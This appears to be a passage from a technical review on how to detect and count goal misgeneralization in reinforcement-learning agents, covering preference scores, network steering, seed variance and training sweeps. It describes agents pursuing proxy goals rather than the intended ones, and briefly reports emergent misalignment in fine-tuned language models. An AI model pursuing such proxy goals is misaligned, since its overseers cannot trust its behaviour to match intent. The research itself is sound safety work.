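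The test would also be hard to use in a larger environment. The gridworld has at most 400 squares, so the researchers could list every goal and weight them equally. A reward function in CoinRun could depend on anything on the screen, and nobody has a natural list of such functions or a good way to weight them. Calculating p(τ | R) is also difficult. Researchers could train a fresh agent on R and see how likely it is to take the same path, but they would have to do this for every candidate reward function. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

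According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalize perfectly. The observer can do both in a toy game, but the agents rarely act optimally or generalize perfectly. They get stuck, make random moves and misread unfamiliar levels, so a few episodes are seldom enough to determine which goal an agent is pursuing.

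### When the actor and the critic disagree

Even with few candidate goals, two parts of the same agent may favour different ones. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Training uses the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's choices. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image.

Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall, where the coin had been in training. The coin itself made no discernible difference, so the critic had evidently learned to associate reward with the end of the level.

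When the wall was permeable, the actor always went straight through it. If it had pursued what the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall. The actor therefore learned the proxy "go right" and the critic learned "get to the wall", instead of the goal of getting the coin.

The actor is the part to classify when counting learned goals, since it alone determines what the agent does after training. Reading off the critic's estimates for a set of images would take less compute than running thousands of episodes, but in CoinRun it would have identified the wrong proxy. The critic could still matter if training continued in levels with a permeable wall, because its estimates might pull the actor back towards the wall.

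### Preference scores

A researcher who wants to compare more than two possible targets can give each a score. This approach, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is also the basis of chess ratings. If object A has score s_A and object B has score s_B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two objects have equal scores, the agent should choose each one 50 per cent of the time. If one object's score is higher by 1, the agent should choose it about 73 per cent of the time. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2, and the agent should choose A over C about 88 per cent of the time. The model therefore predicts choices between objects that the researcher has never tested together.

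These predictions can fail, so checking them tests whether the agent has consistent preferences at all. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young used the method to study agents trained on one target after another, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects. They split the pairs into four groups, used three of the groups to fit a score for each of the 24 objects, and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each pair of the fourth. After repeating this for each group, they had predicted 89.73 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had learned to reach a single object at a time.

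That figure measures only which object the agent chose more often, so it doesn't show that the predicted percentages were right. Accidents also distort these percentages. Suppose accidents are as common as in the 5 by 5 maze and an agent always pursues A over B, B over C, and A over C. Each choice rate will be about 80 per cent. Scores fitted to the first two pairs would predict that the agent chooses A over C in 94 per cent of episodes, but accidents would keep the actual rate at about 80 per cent. It would be better to correct the choice rates for accidents before fitting the scores.

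Preference scores also let a researcher treat reaching nothing as another option. In a later part of Brown and Young's study, an object's score has to exceed the score of an episode that runs out of time. A low score for every object then indicates incompetence or indifference, while a high score for one object indicates a real preference. But the scores describe only one trained agent, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so we can't tell from their data how often a given training procedure would lead to the same preferences.

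### One network with several goals

So far we have assumed that an agent has a goal, or at least a stable order of preference, and that the task is to find it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a maze network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed randomly within the 5 by 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, towards the corner in others, and to neither in a few.

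They tested whether the network's choice between the cheese and the corner was random. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept those that had the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model (a logistic regression) using three features of the maze predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes.

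The network was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because the mouse has to walk around walls, so for a given number of steps, that distance should make no difference to an efficient cheese-seeker. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, and that the network has several goals, each active in different circumstances.

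The evidence for the straight-line effect is fairly thin, though. Leaving that feature out lowers the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, while leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowers it to 75.9. Mini and colleagues also fitted the model to thirteen networks, including this one, each trained with a different size of cheese region. In all thirteen, cheese-seeking was less likely when the cheese was farther from the corner or more steps away. A longer straight-line distance made it less likely in nine, had no effect in three and had the opposite effect in one.

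One could also describe a network whose choices depend on the number of steps as having a single goal that values both the cheese and the corner. It would choose the cheese when the cheese was close and the corner otherwise. This description is harder to reconcile with the straight-line effect, but it fits much of the other evidence. Under either description, calling the agent a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker leaves out what determines its choices.

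### Editing the network

The network detects cheese that is far from the corner, and sometimes goes to the corner anyway. This matters because a network that failed to detect distant cheese might go to the corner through poor perception rather than a second goal. Mini and colleagues examined the network's internal representation of the maze, which about halfway through consists of 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They found by inspection that eleven of these channels track the cheese. In the channel they show in most detail, the high values move with the cheese, including when it is well outside the training region.

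To check that the channels influence behaviour, they replaced the values in all eleven with values from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

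Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse. Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that point in the network, often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work everywhere. Moving the cheese steered the mouse better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese as well.

Another edit made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. The researchers recorded the network's internal values with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese present and once without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse tended to head for the corner region instead. Adding the vector did not increase cheese-seeking.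 They made a similar vector for the top right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there.

Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Mini and colleagues think the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location, rather than removing a goal of reaching cheese. The edits show that information about the cheese affects the mouse's choices and that the mouse stays competent without it, but they don't establish that the network stores two goals as separate parts.

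### What context does to a count

If an agent's choice depends on the maze, a researcher can include the maze in the model. The logistic regression that Mini and colleagues used has the same form as the formula for preference scores. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three distances, the difference between the scores of the cheese and the corner becomes

s_cheese − s_corner + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃,

where the numbers b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure how strongly each distance affects the choice. An agent with one fixed preference has all three close to zero. Context-dependent goals can therefore be measured, and two agents with different sensitivities can be compared.

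A yes-or-no count depends more on the mix of test levels. An agent might go to the cheese in 90 per cent of levels where the cheese is near the corner and in 30 per cent of levels where it is far away. If 70 per cent of the test levels are of the first kind, the agent reaches the cheese in 72 per cent of all test levels. If 30 per cent are of the first kind, that figure falls to 48 per cent. A researcher who classifies agents by what they do in most levels would conclude from the first test that the agent had learned the intended goal, and from the second that it had learned the proxy.

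The same problem arises with the real network. A majority rule would classify it as a cheese-seeker, at 71.4 per cent, although Mini and colleagues picked it as an example of goal misgeneralization. They could have raised the figure by keeping only the mazes in which the cheese lies on the way to the corner, or lowered it by choosing mazes with the cheese further away. Any run-level frequency therefore depends on the mix of test levels as well as on the threshold for classifying a run.

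How much this matters depends on the training. Mini and colleagues left out the two networks trained with the smallest cheese regions, a single square and 2 by 2 squares, because these didn't pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. "Goes to the corner" describes those two networks well, so a yes-or-no count loses little information. The mixed behaviour appeared in networks that had seen more varied cheese positions in training, and so had sometimes lost reward by going straight to the corner. Experiments that vary α create the same kind of pressure, so they are likely to produce agents that are hard to classify. For those experiments, it makes sense to fix the test levels in advance and to report, alongside the count, how each agent's choices vary with the position of the cheese.

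## Counting outcomes across random seeds

Even when researchers can tell which goal an agent has learned, they have to train many agents to find out how often training produces each goal. Most published figures on goal misgeneralization don't come from many agents. Langosco and colleagues, for example, measured an 89 per cent preference for the yellow gem from 102 choices by one trained agent. The 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from 82 to 94 per cent, so the figure is fairly precise for that agent. But an agent trained with another seed might prefer the red line, and more episodes with the first agent wouldn't show this.

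The 50,000 CoinRun levels Armstrong and colleagues used and the 5,239 mazes Mini and colleagues analysed are also episode counts. Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralization in each of their games was consistent across multiple seeds, but don't say how many.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues train with several seeds and plot the average score with a band of one standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether the agents are alike or split into two groups, but the width of the band helps. With eight seeds and an average of 0.5, the largest possible standard error is about 0.19, which occurs only if four agents score 1 and four score 0. If all eight scored close to 0.5, the standard error would be close to zero.

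Research on language models often reports episode-level figures as well. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow field leads it to give misaligned answers to unrelated prompts. Three models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, each answered 168 such prompts eight times. Of the medical model's 1,344 answers, 360 (26.8 per cent) were misaligned, compared with 34.5 per cent for the finance model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model. Because there was only one model per field, the gap between finance and sports could come from the field or from the seed.

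### Retraining the same maze agent

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes, so they could observe the differences between runs directly. They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds, changing only the seed between runs. When they tested the agents with a red line and a yellow gem, most stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were competent but had no preference.

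They then tested the same 100 agents with a green line in place of the red one. Many agents now preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less competent. The share of runs that "learned colour" therefore depends on the test objects. Most of these agents appear to go by colour when the line is red, but many of the same agents appear to go by shape when it is green.

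Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way the network receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either grid, and it learns to use one more or less arbitrarily. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem more easily than a green line, so it goes to the gem. They suggest that the agents that preferred the green line had learned to rely on the green grid. On this account, the apparent preference for shape is largely a by-product of which colour grid the agent relies on.

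To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a pure red line is visible only in the red grid and a pure green line only in the green grid. Given one line of each colour, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference, which suggests that those agents used both grids. An agent that relies on the green grid can't see the red line, so it should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. The agents' preferences for green over red accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their preferences for the gem over the red line (an R-squared of 0.56).

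They had expected a closer fit. Noise in the tests probably explains little of the remaining mismatch, since a rate measured over 1,000 mazes is rarely wrong by more than 3 percentage points. Some agents may have learned about shape as well. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, an order that the colour channels alone don't explain.

Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears in only one grid, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went for the line and half for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Colour channels explain much of the variation across seeds in one group of agents, but there must be other causes.

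Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour grids, so agents can solve the task in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two others had no preference between the white line they had trained on and a yellow line, as if they ignored the blue grid. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines in a single pure colour.

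### How much a count of runs can show

One run in 512 is about 0.2 per cent, but the true frequency could be quite different. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.005 per cent to 1.1 per cent, or from about one run in 20,000 to one in 90. If the true frequency were at the lower limit, 512 runs would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of producing one or more such agents. If it were at the upper limit, they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing one or none.

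Even this interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it assumes that the researchers decided in advance which behaviour to count. Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead searched 22 measurements of each of 512 agents for outliers, and with that many measurements some agent is almost bound to be unique in some way. One of their outliers slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which they put down to chance. Agent-439's preference is surely real, since 1,000 mazes are plenty to establish a strong preference in one agent. But to estimate how rare such a preference is, they would need new runs. If the true frequency is one in 512, another 512 runs would contain no such agent about 37 per cent of the time.

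A count of zero also leaves room for a substantial frequency. If each run has a probability p of producing the proxy, the probability that none of n runs does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For eight runs the bound is 31 per cent, and for 100 runs it is 3 per cent. When n is large, 3/n is a good approximation. The same formula applies when every run produces the proxy, with p as the frequency of the other outcome. For example, if the "multiple" seeds in the original experiments were three, and all three agents pursued the proxy, as many as 63 per cent of runs could still turn out differently.

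| Number of runs | Highest frequency compatible with zero cases (one-sided 95%) | 95% interval if half the runs are cases | GPU time at 40 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 16% to 84% | 5 hours |
| 10 | 26% | 19% to 81% | 7 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% to 64% | 33 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 40% to 60% | 67 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 46% to 54% | 333 hours |

When the proxy frequency is near 50 per cent, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. A margin of 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 runs, and a margin of 5 points takes about 385. Comparing two training conditions takes more runs. Suppose agents learn the proxy in 30 per cent of runs under one condition and 50 per cent under another. A researcher needs about 90 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the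 frequencies are 10 and 20 per cent, the researcher needs about 200 runs in each. With ten runs per condition, finding the proxy in three runs under one condition and five under the other would be almost no evidence of a difference.

The number of runs needed to study a rare outcome depends on how many cases the researcher needs to see. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-512 outcome at least once, a researcher needs about 1,530 runs, or around 1,000 GPU hours in the small maze. Estimating the outcome's frequency to within about half its value takes around 16 cases, or about 8,200 runs.

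### Why more episodes don't help

Suppose ten agents each play 1,000 test episodes, and five always pursue the proxy while the other five never do. The average rate is 50 per cent over 10,000 episodes. Each agent's first episode shows what it will do in the other 999, so the experiment contains only ten independent observations, and the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Treating all 10,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points.

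The general formula separates the two sources of chance. Let n be the number of agents, m the number of episodes each one plays, μ the average proxy rate across all possible runs and s² the variance of that rate between runs. The standard error of the measured average is the square root of

s²/n + (μ(1 − μ) − s²)/(nm).

The first term reflects chance in which agents training produced, and the second reflects chance in what they did in the test. Playing more episodes reduces only the second. For the all-or-nothing agents, s² is 0.25, so the first term is 0.025 and the second is zero. If the agents' rates instead varied around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, increasing the episodes per agent from 100 to 1,000, or 9,000 more in total, would reduce the standard error only from 3.5 points to 3.2.

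Researchers can easily make the mistake of adding test episodes instead of training runs with new seeds, because testing takes so little compute. In the 5 by 5 maze, a competent agent finishes 1,000 test episodes in about 4,000 steps, whereas training it takes 10 million.

The same problem arises throughout machine learning. Researchers call its cause underspecification, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed in several domains that retraining a model with a new seed can change its performance on data unlike the training data, even when its ordinary test score stays the same.

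Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of BERT, a widely used language model from Google, with different seeds. They distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the training procedure. Most published results on BERT supported only the first kind because they rested on a few released models. Few were available because one training run took about 1,700 hours of processor time on Google's specialized chips. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later pointed to visible outliers among these 25 models on a test of gender bias.

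Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to measure uncertainty about the procedure. It randomly draws a new set of seeds from the existing ones, allowing repeats, does the same for the test examples, and recalculates the average. Repeating this many times gives a spread of averages that reflects chance in both the seeds and the test examples. For the ten all-or-nothing agents, the spread would correctly be about 16 points. The method fails when every agent does the same thing, because every new set then gives the same average and the apparent error is zero. The one-sided bound works better in that case.

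Sellam and colleagues also recommend pairing models that start from the same trained copy when testing an intervention. Similar pairing could reduce the number of runs needed to compare training conditions in a gridworld. If two agents start from the same initial weights but train with different values of α, they partly share any effect of those weights on the learned goal, so the difference between the two conditions is less noisy. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the initial weights influence the goal. Pairing can't help when the networks differ in size, because the same seed then produces unrelated weights.

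### Two-peaked outcomes and cut-offs

A run-level frequency makes most sense if agents fall into distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such groups in a language task that closely resembles the maze experiments. They trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The second rule is the correct one in English. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

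Every question in the training data fits both rules, so the simpler rule serves as a proxy that never fails in training. On the test sentences, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100 per cent, and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0. Zhao and colleagues also trained the models to copy statements, and varied how many of those statements had a clause in the middle, a structure that encourages the correct rule. They trained 80 models for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the statements had this structure, the models split between scores of 0 and scores of 80 to 100 per cent. Even when all the statements had it, some models learned the simpler rule.

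An average would hide this split. When 90 per cent of the statements had the structure, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 and some scored 0. If seven in ten six-layer models had scored 100 and the rest 0, both groups would have averaged about 70 per cent, even though each six-layer model would have applied one rule consistently and the three-layer models applied neither consistently.

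Two apparent peaks can also arise by chance in a small sample. Zhao and colleagues checked theirs with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the closest single-peaked distribution. The peaks in the question task were statistically significant. They also appeared when the researchers replaced the percentage of correct answers with the model's loss, a continuous measure of how much probability it gives to the right answer. The peaks were therefore not simply a result of marking each answer right or wrong.

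If the agents' rates form two well-separated peaks, nearly any cut-off between them gives the same count, but otherwise the cut-off can decide the result. Suppose ten agents pursue the proxy in 97, 95, 93, 88, 82, 78, 74, 66, 52 and 9 per cent of episodes, after correction for accidents. Nine of the ten runs count as having learned the proxy with a cut-off of 50 per cent, five with 80 per cent, and three with 90 per cent. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing these rates can report almost any frequency, and the intervals in the table above no longer apply. It is better to fix the cut-off beforehand, perhaps using pilot runs that don't enter the final count, and to publish every agent's rate so that others can try different cut-offs. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful above 20 per cent accuracy in an addition task and above 50 per cent in a counting task, but they also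 plotted the full distributions.

Some runs belong to neither group. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 models on each of several mixtures of data for the same question task. All of them answered ordinary test sentences perfectly. On the sentences that separate the rules, every model whose accuracy settled ended at either 0 or 100 per cent, but other models kept swinging between high and low accuracy. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive copies.

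If a researcher tests only the final copy of an unstable model, its classification depends on when training stopped. Gridworld agents could also be unstable, so it seems sensible to test several copies of each agent saved late in training and to count unstable agents separately.

Researchers should also set the rule for excluding incompetent agents in advance. In the experiment with red and green lines on a black background, the agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line did not. A strict competence requirement would exclude more of the agents that preferred red and make the preference for green look more common than it was. Reporting the count with and without the excluded agents would reveal this bias.

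### How much language models vary from seed to seed

Results sometimes vary little between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was largely consistent across seeds. The paper identifies only two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size and both with sudden spikes in the training loss. Two outliers in ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often they occur at that size, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 per cent.

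Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare the answers of models trained from different seeds. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it was about 0.5 for most of training. If there are four options and two models each choose them equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

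*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found sharper differences on single skills, using Pythia models with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Only some seeds learned to do this at the smaller sizes, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent at each of those two sizes.

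The two results are compatible, because an average over many questions can be stable across seeds even when individual skills vary. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their own models. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of training loss had one smooth peak, while the distributions of scores on particular tests had several. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models grow more alike across seeds late in training, but it measures this as an average over tokens, the pieces of text a model predicts. A proxy goal affects behaviour where the training data don't determine what to do, so agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence that different seeds produce the same goal.

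Comparing several fine-tuning seeds of a large model is expensive and therefore rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three seeds to study cognitive biases. It combines their results partly by majority vote, taking the direction of bias that appears most often. This is a reasonable way to describe typical behaviour but a poor way to find less common outcomes. A bias that appeared in 30 per cent of runs would win a vote of three only about 22 per cent of the time.

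Zhao and colleagues found a way to get many runs from a larger model with less compute. They took the trained 500-million-parameter language model Qwen2.5, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, and continued training the whole network. They did this 80 times for each mixture of training data. When a tenth of the data came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, the models formed two groups, one scoring near zero because it had not learned the answer format and one scoring at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. But the 80 models began with identical weights in all their other layers, so they may vary less than models trained from scratch. If the original training had already fixed a goal in those layers, all 80 could inherit it, and counting them would not show how often the original training produces that goal.

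## Varying how often the proxy fails during training

A count of the runs that learn the proxy applies only to the mixture of levels used in training. Several researchers have therefore repeated their experiments at different values of α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing, to see how often the proxy must fail before agents stop learning it.

### What an agent loses by pursuing the proxy

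Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses the fact that, with returns scaled between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most α on average. Suppose α = 0.01 and the best possible average return is 0.95. The agent that always pursues the proxy then averages at least 0.94. If training can stop anywhere within ε = 0.02 of the best, it can produce any agent that averages 0.93 or more, including this one. That would remain true if clumsy navigation lowered the agent's average by another 0.01.

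The size of the loss also determines when training would have to rule out this agent. If the agent loses more than C in every distinguishing level, its average loss is more than αC. With C = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, training that gets within ε of the best performance can't produce this agent once α reaches about 0.022. An agent that goes for the proxy in only half of the distinguishing levels loses about half as much, so training could still produce it until α is roughly twice as large.

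Theorem 1 shows only that misgeneralization is possible, not how often it happens. Nobody knows ε in advance, because it depends on the algorithm and on how long training lasts. In the gridworlds, where the discount factor is 0.999, taking ten unnecessary steps in every level lowers the return by about 0.01. At α = 0.01, an agent could therefore gain as much by shortening its routes as by learning to fetch displaced cheese.

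Rare levels also arrive irregularly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues update the agent after each batch of 256 levels. At α = 0.001, the probability that a batch contains at least one distinguishing level is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.23.

About three in four updates therefore contain no evidence against the proxy. The share of batches containing a distinguishing level rises to 92 per cent at α = 0.01 and falls to 2.5 per cent at α = 0.0001.

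### What the sweeps found

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Seeds per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | share of levels with a randomly placed coin | several, number not stated | large improvement at 2% |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | size of the corner region that can hold the cheese, from 1 to 16 | several, number not stated | agents rely on location until the region is quite large |
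| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | how far from the right-hand end the coin can be | 10, averaged | coins in the rightmost 20% of the level are enough |
| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | 8, average with a band of one standard error | ordinary training needs about 10% |
| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | average with a band of one standard error | ordinary training needs about 10% |
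| Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | average with a band of one standard error | ordinary training needs about 1% |

In their CoinRun sweep, Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They measured incompetence, where the agent died or got stuck, in levels like those used in training. They measured goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins, by counting how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end. Misgeneralization became much rarer when 2 per cent of training levels had random coins, and rarer still with more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later said that 2 per cent prevents goal misgeneralization, but the original paper claimed only a great improvement. The sweep included no share between zero and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might also have helped.

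The maze sweep instead varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear. If every square in the region were open and equally likely to hold the cheese, the cheese would be outside the exact corner in three quarters of levels for a 2 by 2 region, and in 96 per cent for a 5 by 5 region. By the definition of α, the proxy "go to the corner" would then fail in most training levels. Yet the agents kept using location as a proxy, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. A mouse that heads for the corner and then looks around nearby would lose little reward on these levels, so a high α was not enough to discourage the proxy. The cheese also had to be far enough from the corner to make this strategy fail.

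Shah and colleagues also varied distance in their version of CoinRun. They chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so "the rightmost 20 per cent" means positions at 80, 90 and 100 per cent. The coin was therefore short of the end in about two thirds of training levels. This 20 per cent is a range of positions, so it can't be compared with the 2 per cent in the other CoinRun sweep, which is a share of levels.

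Agents trained with this modest variety collected coins placed anywhere in the level. In randomly selected recordings on a companion page, *coinrun videos*, the agent trained with a fixed coin dodges the monsters, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, while the agent trained on the rightmost 20 per cent fetches the coin. The fixed-coin agents also scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they apparently got coins only by accident. This is a slightly purer case of misgeneralization than the one Langosco and colleagues found, in which agents may have been weakly attracted to the coin.

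For each of the ten seeds, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the agent that had earned the highest average reward at any point in training, and tested it on 1,000 episodes. This choice could favour the intended goal when some training coins are displaced, because a version that fetches them earns more and may be selected over a final agent that pursues the proxy. Researchers counting how many runs end in a proxy goal should test the final agents, or report results for both versions.

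Oddly, a little variety near the end of a CoinRun level is enough, while the maze agent needs to see cheese across much of the maze. The difference may come from what each agent sees. CoinRun scrolls with the character, so a coin just ahead looks much the same wherever it is in the level. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so cheese in the bottom left appears in a part of the image where the agent has never seen cheese before. Neither paper tests this explanation.

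The gridworld sweep of Abdel Sadek and colleagues is the only one to reach very small values of α. Their ordinary method, domain randomization, fills each batch with new levels drawn at random from the fixed mixture. With it, agents in both Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests misgeneralized unless about a tenth or more of the levels were distinguishing. They used eight seeds in Cheese in the Corner. If α rose in tenfold steps, the 1,200 GPU hours they report for their main experiments would also cover about eight seeds in each of the other two games.

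Their graphs show the average return, so these thresholds are not run-level frequencies. In Cheese in the Corner, they also tested the first-seed agent from each setting in 122 levels that differed only in the cheese's position. As α rose, the agents reached the cheese in more of the positions, but some still failed in a few. An intermediate average in that game may therefore come from agents that reach the cheese in only some positions, as well as from a mixture of successful and unsuccessful runs.

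### Why similar games have different thresholds

Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish use the same maze size, network and number of training steps, yet ordinary training needs about ten times as many distinguishing levels in the first. That factor is rough. If α goes up in tenfold steps and agents in the corner game fail at 1 per cent but succeed at 10, the threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 10 per cent in that game, and between 0.1 and 1 per cent in the dish game. The two thresholds might both be close to 1 per cent, or they might differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

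If the gap is real, the way the games present their objects can't explain it. The extra dish grids favour the proxy, so with one grid per object, the dish game would need even fewer distinguishing levels and the gap would be wider.

Levels with unreachable cheese don't explain it either. They change the effective α in the corner game by about 10%, but the explanation has to account for a difference closer to a factor of ten.

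Abdel Sadek and colleagues also varied where the cheese could appear in the corner game's distinguishing levels, from a small region around the corner to the whole maze. Ordinary training did badly with every size of region, so restricting the cheese to squares near the corner didn't cause the failure. But since the agents failed even when the cheese could be anywhere, this experiment can't show how much the size of the region would matter at a higher α.

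A better but untested explanation is that the agent learns different things from ordinary levels in the two games. In the dish game, the cheese and the dish move together from level to level, so the agent must learn to find objects and navigate to them. It needs the distinguishing levels only to learn which object matters. In the corner game, the cheese is in the same place in every ordinary level, so the agent can do perfectly there without looking at the cheese grid. It can learn to find cheese elsewhere only from the distinguishing levels.

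Learning about cheese positions partly one by one would take more examples. With about 1.56 million training levels and a 13 by 13 maze, an α of 0.01 gives the agent around 92 distinguishing levels for each possible cheese position, and an α of 0.1 gives it around 920. The blind spots fit this account, since an agent that learns this way could easily miss some positions. Researchers could test the explanation by altering the dish game so that the cheese and dish are always together in the top left corner in ordinary levels. If the explanation is right, the dish game should then need about as many distinguishing levels as the corner game.

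Keys and Chests probably has a high threshold because its distinguishing levels penalize the proxy only weakly, so the proxy persists at a larger α. But the comparison is confounded, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained these agents for twice as many steps and gave them ten times the usual bonus for varying their actions.

### Choosing levels by regret

A training method that picks its own levels can change α during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied methods that prefer levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets:

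regret(π, θ) = max V_R(θ) − V_R(π, θ).

A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a regret close to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere but reachable. If a second program, called the adversary, chooses levels to maximize regret, it will therefore pick levels where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner, as long as the mouse keeps ignoring the cheese.

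The ideal version of this training is called minimax expected regret. It selects the agent with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the agent's expected regret on the mix of levels where it does worst. By Theorem 2, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels it might meet after training. This is because the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret. The minimum is therefore 0, and an agent within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every mix.

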